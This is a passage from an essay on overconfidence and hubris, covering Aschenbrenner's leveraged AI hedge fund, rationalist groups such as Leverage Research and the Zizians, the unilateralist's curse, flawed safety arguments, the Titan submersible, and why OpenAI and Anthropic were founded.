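Reports of Aschenbrenner's losses describe debt and falling share prices but no theft, so there is no need to separate the effects of self-belief from those of theft. Aschenbrenner had worked for FTX's charity and then as a researcher at OpenAI. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, which argued that he was one of the few people who could see what was coming in AI. A month later, when he was in his early twenties and had never managed money, he started a hedge fund with the same name.

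Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund bought shares in companies that supply chips, memory and computing power for AI, and bet that the shares of software companies such as Adobe would fall. The fund had gained more than 1,000% by the summer of 2026, according to Son's CNBC article *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026). AsiaOne reported in *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) that people called him the "Nostradamus of AI".

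In July the chip shares fell and the software shares he had bet against rose, so both halves of the portfolio lost money. The fund's lenders demanded cash, and it had to sell the positions it had built with borrowed money to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, at a discount. According to Son, the fund's assets fell from $45 billion earlier that month to about $10 billion.

He also cites reports that the fund's leverage reached as much as 400%. Leverage is the value of what an investor holds divided by the money that is really hers. At four times, $1 of investors' capital and $3 of loans buy $4 of shares. Ignoring interest,

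change in capital = leverage × change in the price of the shares

If the shares fall by 25%, the $4 becomes $3. The fund owes all of that to its lenders, so its investors have nothing.

The fund gets into trouble well before that. If the shares fall by only 10%, they are worth $3.60 and the investors' capital shrinks from $1 to $0.60. The fund now holds shares worth six times its capital without having bought any more. To get back to four times, it has to sell $1.20 of shares, a third of what it holds, just after prices have dropped. A large fund's sales push prices down further, which can trigger another demand from its lenders.

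In an earlier CNBC report, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, Faber (2026) noted that four of the fund's largest known holdings had fallen by more than 35% in July. If the fund had held only those shares at four times leverage, its investors would have lost all their money and its lenders some of theirs. The fund survived, so its overall leverage must have been lower or its other holdings must have offset some of the losses. Faber described a $24 billion fund, whereas Son's figure was $45 billion. If the larger number counted everything the fund held and the smaller only its investors' capital, its leverage was about 1.9, and a 35% fall in its holdings would have cost investors about 66% of their capital. That is close to the loss the fund later reported, though it may be a coincidence.

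Kelly's rule has a version for borrowed money:

best leverage = expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing ÷ variance

The variance is the square of how much the return typically swings in a year. Suppose the swing is 40%, which is modest for AI shares, so that the variance is 0.16. Four times leverage is then right only for someone who expects the shares to beat the cost of borrowing by 64% a year. Now suppose the true figure is 32%, which would still be a wonderful investment. The best leverage is two. With four, the typical long-run growth above the interest rate is

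4 × 0.32 − (4² × 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0

So an investor could be right that AI shares will soar, borrow twice as much as she should, and typically gain nothing from it.

This is why the fund is a better example of overprecision than of being wrong about AI, whose progress Aschenbrenner had forecast better than most people. An investor who borrows three dollars for each of her own loses everything if prices fall by a quarter before she can get out. If prices typically swing by 40% a year and follow a bell curve, a fall that large has about a 1.5% chance of happening in any given month, which adds up to about 17% over a year. Real markets have more extreme months than a bell curve predicts. A calibrated investor could still hold such a position, but only if she accepted roughly a one-in-six chance of ruin each year.

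Perhaps he did accept it. Hedge fund managers usually keep a share of the profits and don't have to repay losses. Suppose a manager who takes 20% of any gain bets $1 billion of his investors' money on a gamble that is equally likely to double it or lose it all. He makes $200 million if the bet succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so on average he gains $100 million and his investors lose $100 million. A manager paid this way has a reason to borrow heavily even if he judges the odds perfectly. But Aschenbrenner's reputation was also at stake, which would have given him a reason to be cautious.

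The later figures make it harder to call the fund a simple failure. In the first week of August, Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026) reported that the fund had already placed a new $400 million bet. In November the fund told its investors that it had lost 65% after fees from July to September but was still up 88.5% for the first nine months of the year (BigGo Finance, *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%*, 2026).

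Those two numbers imply that the fund had gained about 439% by the end of June. Somebody who invested $100 in January had about $539 in June and $188.50 in September, still a far better result than most funds achieve. Somebody who joined at the start of July had $35 left of every $100 by September and needed a 186% gain to recover. If investors had put in $100 in January and another $900 in July, their $1,000 would have shrunk to about $504, even though the fund's return for the year was positive. Late investors often do worse than the headline return because they miss the earlier gains.

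The letter summed up the fund's new attitude to risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," where "existential risk" means a risk to the fund's survival. Following Kelly's rule would have led to the same policy from the start, since a bettor who uses it never stakes so much that one mistake ruins him. The new policy also counts somewhat against a diagnosis of hubris, because a hubristic leader would blame the market and borrow again. But a manager who has just lost 65% of his investors' money has to promise caution whether or not he has changed his mind.

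### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Bankman-Fried and Aschenbrenner each ran their own company, but most people in the rationalist groups that went wrong were followers, so those groups provide a different kind of evidence. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), Brennan describes interviews with ten people who had been close to such groups. Brennan is a rationalist and knew several of the interviewees personally, which made the interviews unusually candid but also means the essay is an insider's account.

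Members of Leverage Research tried to build a complete theory of psychology. According to their Connection Theory, people could draw a diagram of how their goals and beliefs fitted together and use it to solve their problems. Members also practised "belief reporting", in which someone firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. For example, a woman who was briefly irritated with her partner might report that she didn't love him, and leave him.

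When the theory proved incomplete, some members turned to massage-like bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later many took the occult seriously, until even choosing who would fetch the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

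The Zizians were much more dangerous. Brennan describes them as a loose group of vegan anarchists who hoped to transform humanity through technology, and says they have been linked to six violent deaths. They followed an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) that required them to always escalate when threatened. This rule makes some sense as deterrence, because people who want to avoid a fight will leave you alone if they know that threatening you will start one. But a police officer who stops a car doesn't know the driver's rule and usually can't back down, so escalating leads to a fight.

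Courts had not yet decided the main criminal cases when Brennan wrote, so some claims about who did what are still accusations. The group has no former members who could describe it from the inside, and Brennan calls any account of how it works speculative.

Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the groups' beliefs were the core of the problem, though isolation had made things worse. Scholars of abusive groups, by contrast, often treat beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in threats, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. The best evidence for the interviewees' view is the example of the man accused of killing Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several Zizians. He seems to have had little contact with the group's leader, Ziz, apart from reading her blog, so nobody had much chance to coerce him.

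This is still only one man, and the interviewees relied on introspection to explain their own past, which is unreliable. Someone who has spent years in a group devoted to ideas may naturally blame the ideas. But the Zizians had argued for their decision theory long before any violence, so they didn't invent it afterwards as an excuse.

Brennan blames two habits that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything that follows from a belief. The other is "agency", which means pursuing your goals even when that requires doing something unusual or breaking a rule. Most people who hold an odd theory about the mind or threats do nothing with it, so its mistakes stay harmless, but someone with both habits will test it on her own life and on other people.

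Neither habit requires a high opinion of oneself. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups, told Brennan that rationalists distrust ordinary experts and so try to work things out alone, which some can't do well. Others look for somebody who seems more right than the experts. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. Such a follower has too little confidence in her own judgement and has transferred her trust to a leader or a theory. She may still believe that her group reasons better than everyone else, which is overplacement of the group. But advice to doubt herself more could make her easier to exploit.

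Brennan gives an example from Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members also ended up in an abusive group. Its leader persuaded some of them that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If he was right, almost any amount of their time and money would be well spent on curing him. When a member objected to his behaviour, he asked several others to talk to her about it. If three told him he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent only the one who agreed.

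Most people in these groups would also have found it hard to leave. Many were mentally ill, out of work or cut off from their families, in a region with some of the highest rents in America. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated one another and got their meals, therapy and housing through the organisation. Its smaller research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the sensible groups couldn't check the others. These conditions would make any group dangerous, whatever its members thought of their own rationality.

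The essay's most useful comparison is with groups that turned out well. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also attracted unhappy young people who believed that the future of humanity depended on them. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. People there learned to drive, found programming jobs and played calibration games. At Leverage, too, the teams with a practical task, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed saner than those that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds.

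Benton House and the harmful groups shared most of their beliefs, so the beliefs alone can't explain why some of them went wrong. Brennan thinks the difference was contact with reality. A programmer soon finds out if her code doesn't run, but nobody can show that a theory about a housemate's hidden motives is false. This fits the argument that people become overconfident where they get no clear feedback. However, members who were already struggling may have drifted towards the endless conversations, and knowing how a group ended may have changed how interviewees remember its daily life.

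### Are rationalists unusually prone to this?

One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abusive workplaces and even murders are common, but few involve a theory of decision-making, so the ones that do get more attention.

A rough calculation gives this reply some support. Americans commit around five or six murders a year per 100,000 people. If the rationalist community has had about 10,000 members, as Peng guessed in 2014, that rate would mean five or six murders in ten years. The deaths linked to the Zizians are therefore not obviously more than would be expected by chance in a group of that size.

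But murder is much rarer among people as educated as most rationalists, so the national rate is too generous a standard. The deaths also weren't independent. They all involve one small circle, so in effect the community has had one murderous group, and nobody can estimate a rate from one event. And not every death linked to the group was a murder by a member.

The milder groups are harder to dismiss. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which harmed nobody. If each had 30 members, they would total 180 people, or about 2% of a community of 10,000. Whether that is high depends on how many similar groups form among, say, 10,000 yoga enthusiasts or young evangelicals, and nobody seems to have counted. Brennan points out that the Bay Area had many groups obsessed with psychology before the rationalists arrived.

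### Why failures make poor samples

Selective coverage can make arrogance seem to cause failure even when it doesn't. Suppose there are 1,000 founders, half of whom sound certain of success and half modest. Half of each group fail, so sounding certain has no effect on failure. Journalists write about one in ten of the certain founders who fail, because their old boasts make a good story, but only one in fifty of the modest ones. Readers will then hear about 25 boastful failures and five modest ones, and will conclude that arrogance causes five sixths of failures.

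Aschenbrenner's case also reflects a bias in which funds attract attention from investors and the press. Many funds bet on AI between 2024 and 2026, and those that borrowed most would have gained the most while prices rose. The press noticed them for those gains, but they were also the most likely to crash afterward. An investor who held the same shares without borrowing might have been just as sure of the future, but nobody would have reported their painful July.

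The argument from philosophy has the same problem. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have also given large sums to causes that effective altruists favour, but they gave their own money. Most people who expect AI to transform the world have never joined anything like Leverage. A belief that thousands of people hold without doing harm can't cause harm by itself, though it may raise the risk when combined with something else, such as access to other people's savings or having nowhere else to live.

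Cases are more informative when they include documents from before the outcome, because hindsight can't alter those. Ellison's calculation about the $3 billion existed a year before FTX collapsed, and the interview with Cowen was already public by then. FTX's record is therefore much better evidence of what Bankman-Fried knew and ignored than former members' memories are of what people in Leverage believed. But even a perfect record of one founder can't show how often founders like him succeed. To learn that, somebody would have to start with a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every hedge fund that opened in 2024. They would then score how confident each manager sounded in the first letter to investors and count how many of the confident and the cautious managers' funds survived.

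## Why is overconfidence worse when a technology can do great harm?

Someone who misjudges an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon can kill people who have never heard of her. FTX's customers and Aschenbrenner's investors lost a lot of money, but they had chosen to deal with the men who lost it. Kuhn argues for bold action on the assumption that failure does little harm. With a dangerous technology, one optimist may be able to take a risk on everybody's behalf, and the calculation that the risk is tiny may be wrong.

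### One optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits and released them. He reportedly said a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of what they call the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

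Suppose that releasing some organism would be worth −1 to everyone, where 0 means no change. Each person estimates its value with an error that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and releases it if her estimate is above zero. She will do so only if she overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. If *n* people judge independently,

chance that somebody releases it = 1 − (1 − 0.159)ⁿ

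This comes to 58% for five people and 82% for ten.

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The same kind of selection makes people who start companies too optimistic on average, even if they are unbiased. But a founder who overrates her restaurant mostly loses her own savings and her backers' money, whereas Austin's rabbits affected all of his neighbours.

The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all ten had learned about the organism from the same flawed article, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay closer to 16%. A close community may therefore suffer less from the curse than its size suggests, but for the same reason, agreement among its members is weaker evidence that an action is safe.

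### What overprecision adds

People in this model take their own estimates at face value. A more careful person would also consider how such actions usually turn out. Suppose releases of this kind are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If she knows that the errors in her own estimate have the same standard deviation, she should give that average and her estimate equal weight, and release the organism only if her estimate is above 1. To release it by mistake, she would have to overestimate its value by more than 2, which happens about 2% of the time.

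Now suppose she is overprecise and thinks her typical error is 0.5 when it is really 1. She then gives her own estimate 80% of the weight and goes ahead if that estimate is above 0.25. The table shows how the chance that somebody releases the organism depends on how reliable people think their own estimates are.

| What each person believes about her estimate | One person | Five people | Ten people |
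|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error is 1 (correct) | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| Typical error is 0.5 | 11% | 43% | 67% |
| No error worth allowing for | 16% | 58% | 82% |

Even one overprecise member can make a group more dangerous. If four of the five people are careful and one takes her estimate at face value, the chance of a release rises from 11% to 23%. So the least calibrated member of a community can put it at risk even if the community is well calibrated on average, provided that member has the means to act.

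### Deferring to others

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and it doesn't work when the dangerous act is sharing the information itself.

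They can also correct for the curse in private. Each person asks what the action would be worth if her estimate were the highest in the group, since otherwise someone else would act anyway. Everyone else's decision not to act is evidence that she is wrong. If possible actions are worth 0 on average and vary in value as much as people's errors do, two people should each act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four only when it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people often assume the curse affects every such group, when those who allow for their own fallibility suffer much less from it. That is right, but they need to know how fallible they are, and overprecise people underestimate this.

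Finally, people can act as the group decides even if they still think the group is wrong. They might obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In a group of five, even letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 58% to 16%. A majority vote would cut it to 3%, because three of the five would have to make the same large mistake.

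A vote on whether to make a dangerous organism favours the optimists if only those able to make it can vote, because some people decided early on that nobody should make one and so never learned how. Such a vote also leaves out everyone else who would have to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them.

### The case for acting alone

The same reasoning can stop people from doing good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone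 whose contemporaries disapproved.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of boldness. Scientists now win prizes for originality and may need more restraint than their predecessors. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the cases.

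Ellsberg's colleagues also weren't independent judges. They had similar training and loyalties, so they could all have been wrong for the same reason. A majority vote works well in the model because errors mostly cancel out, but it can't correct an error that most voters share.

Requiring everyone to agree would make things worse. Suppose an action is worth +1 and each of five people has a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it. If any of them can veto it, at least one will block it 58% of the time, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions.

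The danger of overconfidence probably depends most on whether anyone could undo the mistake. A group that wrongly rejects a good idea can usually reconsider it later, though people may suffer in the meantime, as they would if the idea were a vaccine. But when settlers released rabbits in Australia, nobody could remove them once they had spread.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Before physicists switch on a new particle collider, they sometimes calculate the chance that it will destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

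P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, a disaster is unlikely, and you put the chance at one in a thousand again. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

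or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000. Making the calculation more exact would hardly change this, because the first term is already negligible.

One in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate of how often scientific arguments contain serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. These comparisons are rough, since physicists writing a safety report have more time to check their calculations than a nurse on a busy ward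 has to check a dose.

A calculation can also be wrong because its model leaves something out, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal that. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

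Physicists have also made such a mistake in a safety argument. Before a collider called RHIC opened near New York, they put the risk that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. They argued partly that similar collisions happen in nature and the Earth is still here. But people could only observe this on a planet that had survived, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out only after RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the collider was probably safe all along, but the physicists hadn't known that their argument was flawed.

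According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a dangerous black hole. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times the figure he gave. That is still tiny, but using 10⁻⁴⁰ as the total risk is extremely overprecise unless one is practically certain of the physics.

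### How far this argument goes

The weak point in the calculation is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would hardly add to the risk. Ord and colleagues admit that the number is mostly guesswork, but argue that someone who wants to run the experiment should have to justify a low figure.

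The argument does not forbid everything, though a critic might say it does because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The same is true of not dropping it, and without a plausible mechanism the two possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance of one in a million brings the total risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

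Adding a second argument that relies on different assumptions helps much more than refining the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will fail only one time in a million. The total risk in the example then falls to about two in a billion. The physicists who studied the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. They argued that any black hole would evaporate, and then showed that if it didn't, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

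The possibility of error is also a reason to doubt near-certain predictions of catastrophe. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a technology will kill everyone, but there is a 10% chance that her argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. Her overall estimate should be about 91%. A person who starts at 10% or 20% has much less to correct, because her estimate already leaves plenty of room for error.

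People often have to act on warnings without good numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. They had no large trials to cite, only evidence and expert judgement. The paper argues that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence people should need to take a warning seriously. Taken to an extreme, this principle would let anyone stop anything by inventing a big enough disaster, so it works best when the person giving the warning knows the subject and can say what might go wrong.

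### The *Titan*

Stockton Rush, who co-founded and ran the submersible company OceanGate, received many warnings of this kind. His company was based near Seattle, not in Silicon Valley, but he was a founder with great faith in his new technology. On 18 June 2023 its submersible, the *Titan*, imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing Rush and the four people with him. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the disaster preventable.

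The *Titan* had a hull made of carbon fibre instead of the usual steel or titanium. In 2015 a contractor calculated that the design would be more than twice as strong as it needed to be at 6,000 metres, but added that tests on small models had to confirm a key assumption. Four models then imploded, all at pressures equivalent to depths of less than 4,500 metres. The first three failures seem to have started in the end caps, which OceanGate later made from titanium, so they didn't prove that the main cylinder was weak, but they left the calculation unconfirmed. The engineering director proposed another model with titanium caps, which would have cost $100,000 to $150,000, and OceanGate refused.

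In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed 26 parts of the submersible that needed attention and asked for more tests on the hull. In a meeting that Rush recorded, Rush told him and other managers that Lochridge's view was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, and sued him when he complained to a federal workplace safety agency. The agency, which had a backlog, never began its investigation, and he eventually gave up. More than 20 people in the industry also signed a letter urging Rush to follow its safety standards.

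In April 2019 Rush took three people down to 3,760 metres. One of them, an experienced submersible pilot, heard noises like gunshots and warned him that part of the hull might be breaking down. The engineering director refused to approve a trip to the *Titanic*, and weeks later a pilot found a large crack in the hull. OceanGate told its customers that it had cancelled the trip because a support ship had withdrawn, and didn't mention the crack. The engineering director had kept passengers from going to the *Titanic* in a cracked hull, but OceanGate fired him too, and by 2023 his job was vacant.

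The Coast Guard criticises OceanGate for taking passengers to the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down, after only 11 test dives with its new hull, none deeper than 170 metres. OceanGate had also tested the hull four times in a pressure chamber, at the equivalent of 3,875 to 4,250 metres, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. So Rush had good evidence that the hull could survive the pressure, but he didn't know how many times. The Canadian investigators say that engineers would normally put such a hull through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles to find out.

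Rush's safety argument was that sensors would warn him if the hull was about to fail, but nobody had tested whether this argument was sound. A university engineer who had worked on the project told the Coast Guard that the sensors could help decide before a dive whether the hull was still fit, but weren't designed to predict a collapse during one. Even with a warning, surfacing and getting everyone out took at least three and a half hours.

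In July 2022, people aboard the *Titan* heard a loud bang as it was coming up. The sensor readings changed afterwards, but OceanGate didn't inspect the hull thoroughly. A contractor who raised this and other concerns was told she lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early. Each safe return may have made Rush more confident, but the hull was probably wearing out. Judging by the weakest samples the Canadian laboratory measured, the hull could have used up more than 82% of its life before the final dive.

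The Coast Guard attributes the decision to keep diving to financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. OceanGate was running out of money, and Rush had advanced it $1.85 million in the year before the disaster, so he had reason to keep going whatever he believed. But he piloted the last dive himself, and if he had thought the hull might collapse and cared only about the money, he would have sent somebody else. He probably believed the *Titan* was safe, and his need for money gave him a reason not to check.

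Lochridge's list, the recorded meeting and the industry's letter all date from five years before the implosion, so hindsight can't have shaped them. They show that Rush, who had nearly complete control of his company, dismissed people who knew more than he did about the danger. He therefore fits the definition of hubris better than most founders accused of it.

### Who agreed to the risk?

When an ordinary start-up fails, most of the loss falls on people who accepted the risk. Investors lose money they could usually afford to lose, and gains from their other companies may make up for it. Employees lose their jobs, and the founder loses years of work. Customers and suppliers may also have losses, but these are usually limited.

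The *Titan*'s passengers had also signed a waiver that called the vessel experimental and mentioned death, but they didn't know what they were agreeing to. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate exaggerated the new hull's record by including 49 dives made with the old one. The company discussed the waiver in detail only after passengers had paid and travelled to the port, when it was hard to back out. Still, they could have refused to go, whereas the Japanese fisherman killed by fallout from Castle Bravo, which exploded with about twice the expected force, had never agreed to any risk.

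Even accurate estimates of risk may not prevent a harmful gamble when other people bear most of the losses. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning $1 billion and a 10% chance of causing an accident. The accident would wipe out the company's $100 million of capital and cost other people $20 billion, which the company could never repay. On average, the company gains $890 million and everyone else loses $2 billion. An investor who spread money across 100 such companies would be protected against individual failures and could expect to do very well, but the public could expect about ten accidents.

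A founder who cares only about her own company will go ahead even if she knows the odds exactly, so making her better calibrated would protect nobody. Protecting people from her requires making her company pay for the harm, or stopping the company. A founder who cares about everyone equally should go ahead only if the chance of an accident is below about 5%. If she thinks it is 3% when it is 10%, overconfidence alone leads her to go ahead and risk the harm. Overconfidence therefore matters most among people who sincerely want to protect the public, as many founders of AI companies say they do.

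## Did self-belief lead people to build AI that they feared?

Self-belief probably played a part. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared advanced AI before they set out to build it, but they reasoned that somebody would build it anyway and that they would do it better. The belief that they would do it better is a judgement about themselves, and nobody has tested it properly.

### How the companies began

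In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-like pay.

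Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading company in the field, the year before. In a later email, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. OpenAI launched that December. Tech Emails lists the email among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

OpenAI's founders came to distrust one another as well as Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a September 2017 message from two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could use AI to create a dictatorship. But they told Musk that the control he wanted over OpenAI could let him become a dictator too, and they asked Altman whether AI was really his main motivation. According to OpenAI, talks about a for-profit structure ended when the others refused to give Musk full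 control. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, though the emails were written years before it.

OpenAI argued in its April 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have much effect on how AI changes society, because campaigning for safety wouldn't be enough. It also feared a race that left no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building highly capable general AI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help. But the promise applied only if OpenAI itself judged the other project careful enough.

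Some of OpenAI's staff, including Dario Amodei, left and started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has since presented itself as the more responsible company (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if others will build powerful AI regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety among the leaders.

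Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

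### The argument in premises

Both companies rely on roughly the same three premises.

1. Somebody will build advanced AI anyway.
2. We will build it more carefully than they would.
3. Being among the leaders will let us influence how everyone else builds it.

Someone can accept all three and still think AI may kill everybody. Suppose the existing companies would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20%. A new company would run only a 10% risk if it built advanced AI first, and it has a one in four chance of doing so. If it joins them, the total risk is

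0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

So a founder who believed these numbers could build a technology she feared in order to make a disaster less likely.

The calculation leaves out how a new competitor affects the others. If they hurry and their risk rises from 20% to 24%, the total risk becomes 20.5%, and the new company has made things worse. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that joining the race won't speed it up enough to cancel the benefit.

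It also depends heavily on the founder's opinion of herself. If her company's true risk is 18% instead of 10%, joining lowers the total by only half a percentage point. A rise of about 0.7 points in her rivals' risk would then wipe out the gain.

### Would somebody have built it anyway?

The first premise looks strong, because many well-funded groups wanted to build advanced AI and Google's researchers invented the design behind today's language models. Governments have also struggled to restrain such races. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gives an example in his open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year. But governments later agreed to ban biological weapons and limit nuclear tests, so "almost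 definitely not" was a very confident answer.

Saying that AI would be built "anyway" also leaves out when it would be built. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. By the same reasoning, a company that reaches those levels a year or two sooner could greatly increase the risk, even if somebody else would have reached them eventually.

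He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their risks was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, speeding up AI before then took away little useful research time. But it also left governments less time to prepare, and they don't need a dangerous model to experiment on in order to prepare laws.

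Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project also suggests that a project can outlast the reason for starting it. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't, but Joseph Rotblat was almost the only one who left. People who join a project because of a rival therefore need to decide in advance what would make them stop.

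### Does being in front give influence?

Anthropic can point to some success. In 2023 it published a policy that ties its safety measures to how dangerous its models are, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. The order of events fits a race to the top, though the other two companies might have published their policies without Anthropic's example.

An earlier episode fits it less well. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but held it back, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid. Anthropic released Claude the following March. It had given up the chance to release first, which was a sign of sincerity, but holding back gave it no influence over OpenAI, the competitor that mattered most.

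Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks competition instead pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). Both effects could be real, since rivals might copy a safety policy that takes little effort and ignore one that would delay a launch by six months.

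### Everyone else is less careful

The second premise is a claim about placement, like a driver's belief that she drives better than most. Several companies have made this kind of claim about one another, and at most one of them can be right that it is the most careful. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk resigned as its co-chair in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Bengio says each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally.

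For the argument to work, a company only has to be more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place. Some founders surely had good reasons to distrust a competitor. But people who think they could build AI safely are more likely to start a company than people who doubt it, which selects for self-belief in the same way as the unilateralist's curse. Each new company also makes the first premise more convincing to the next group of founders.

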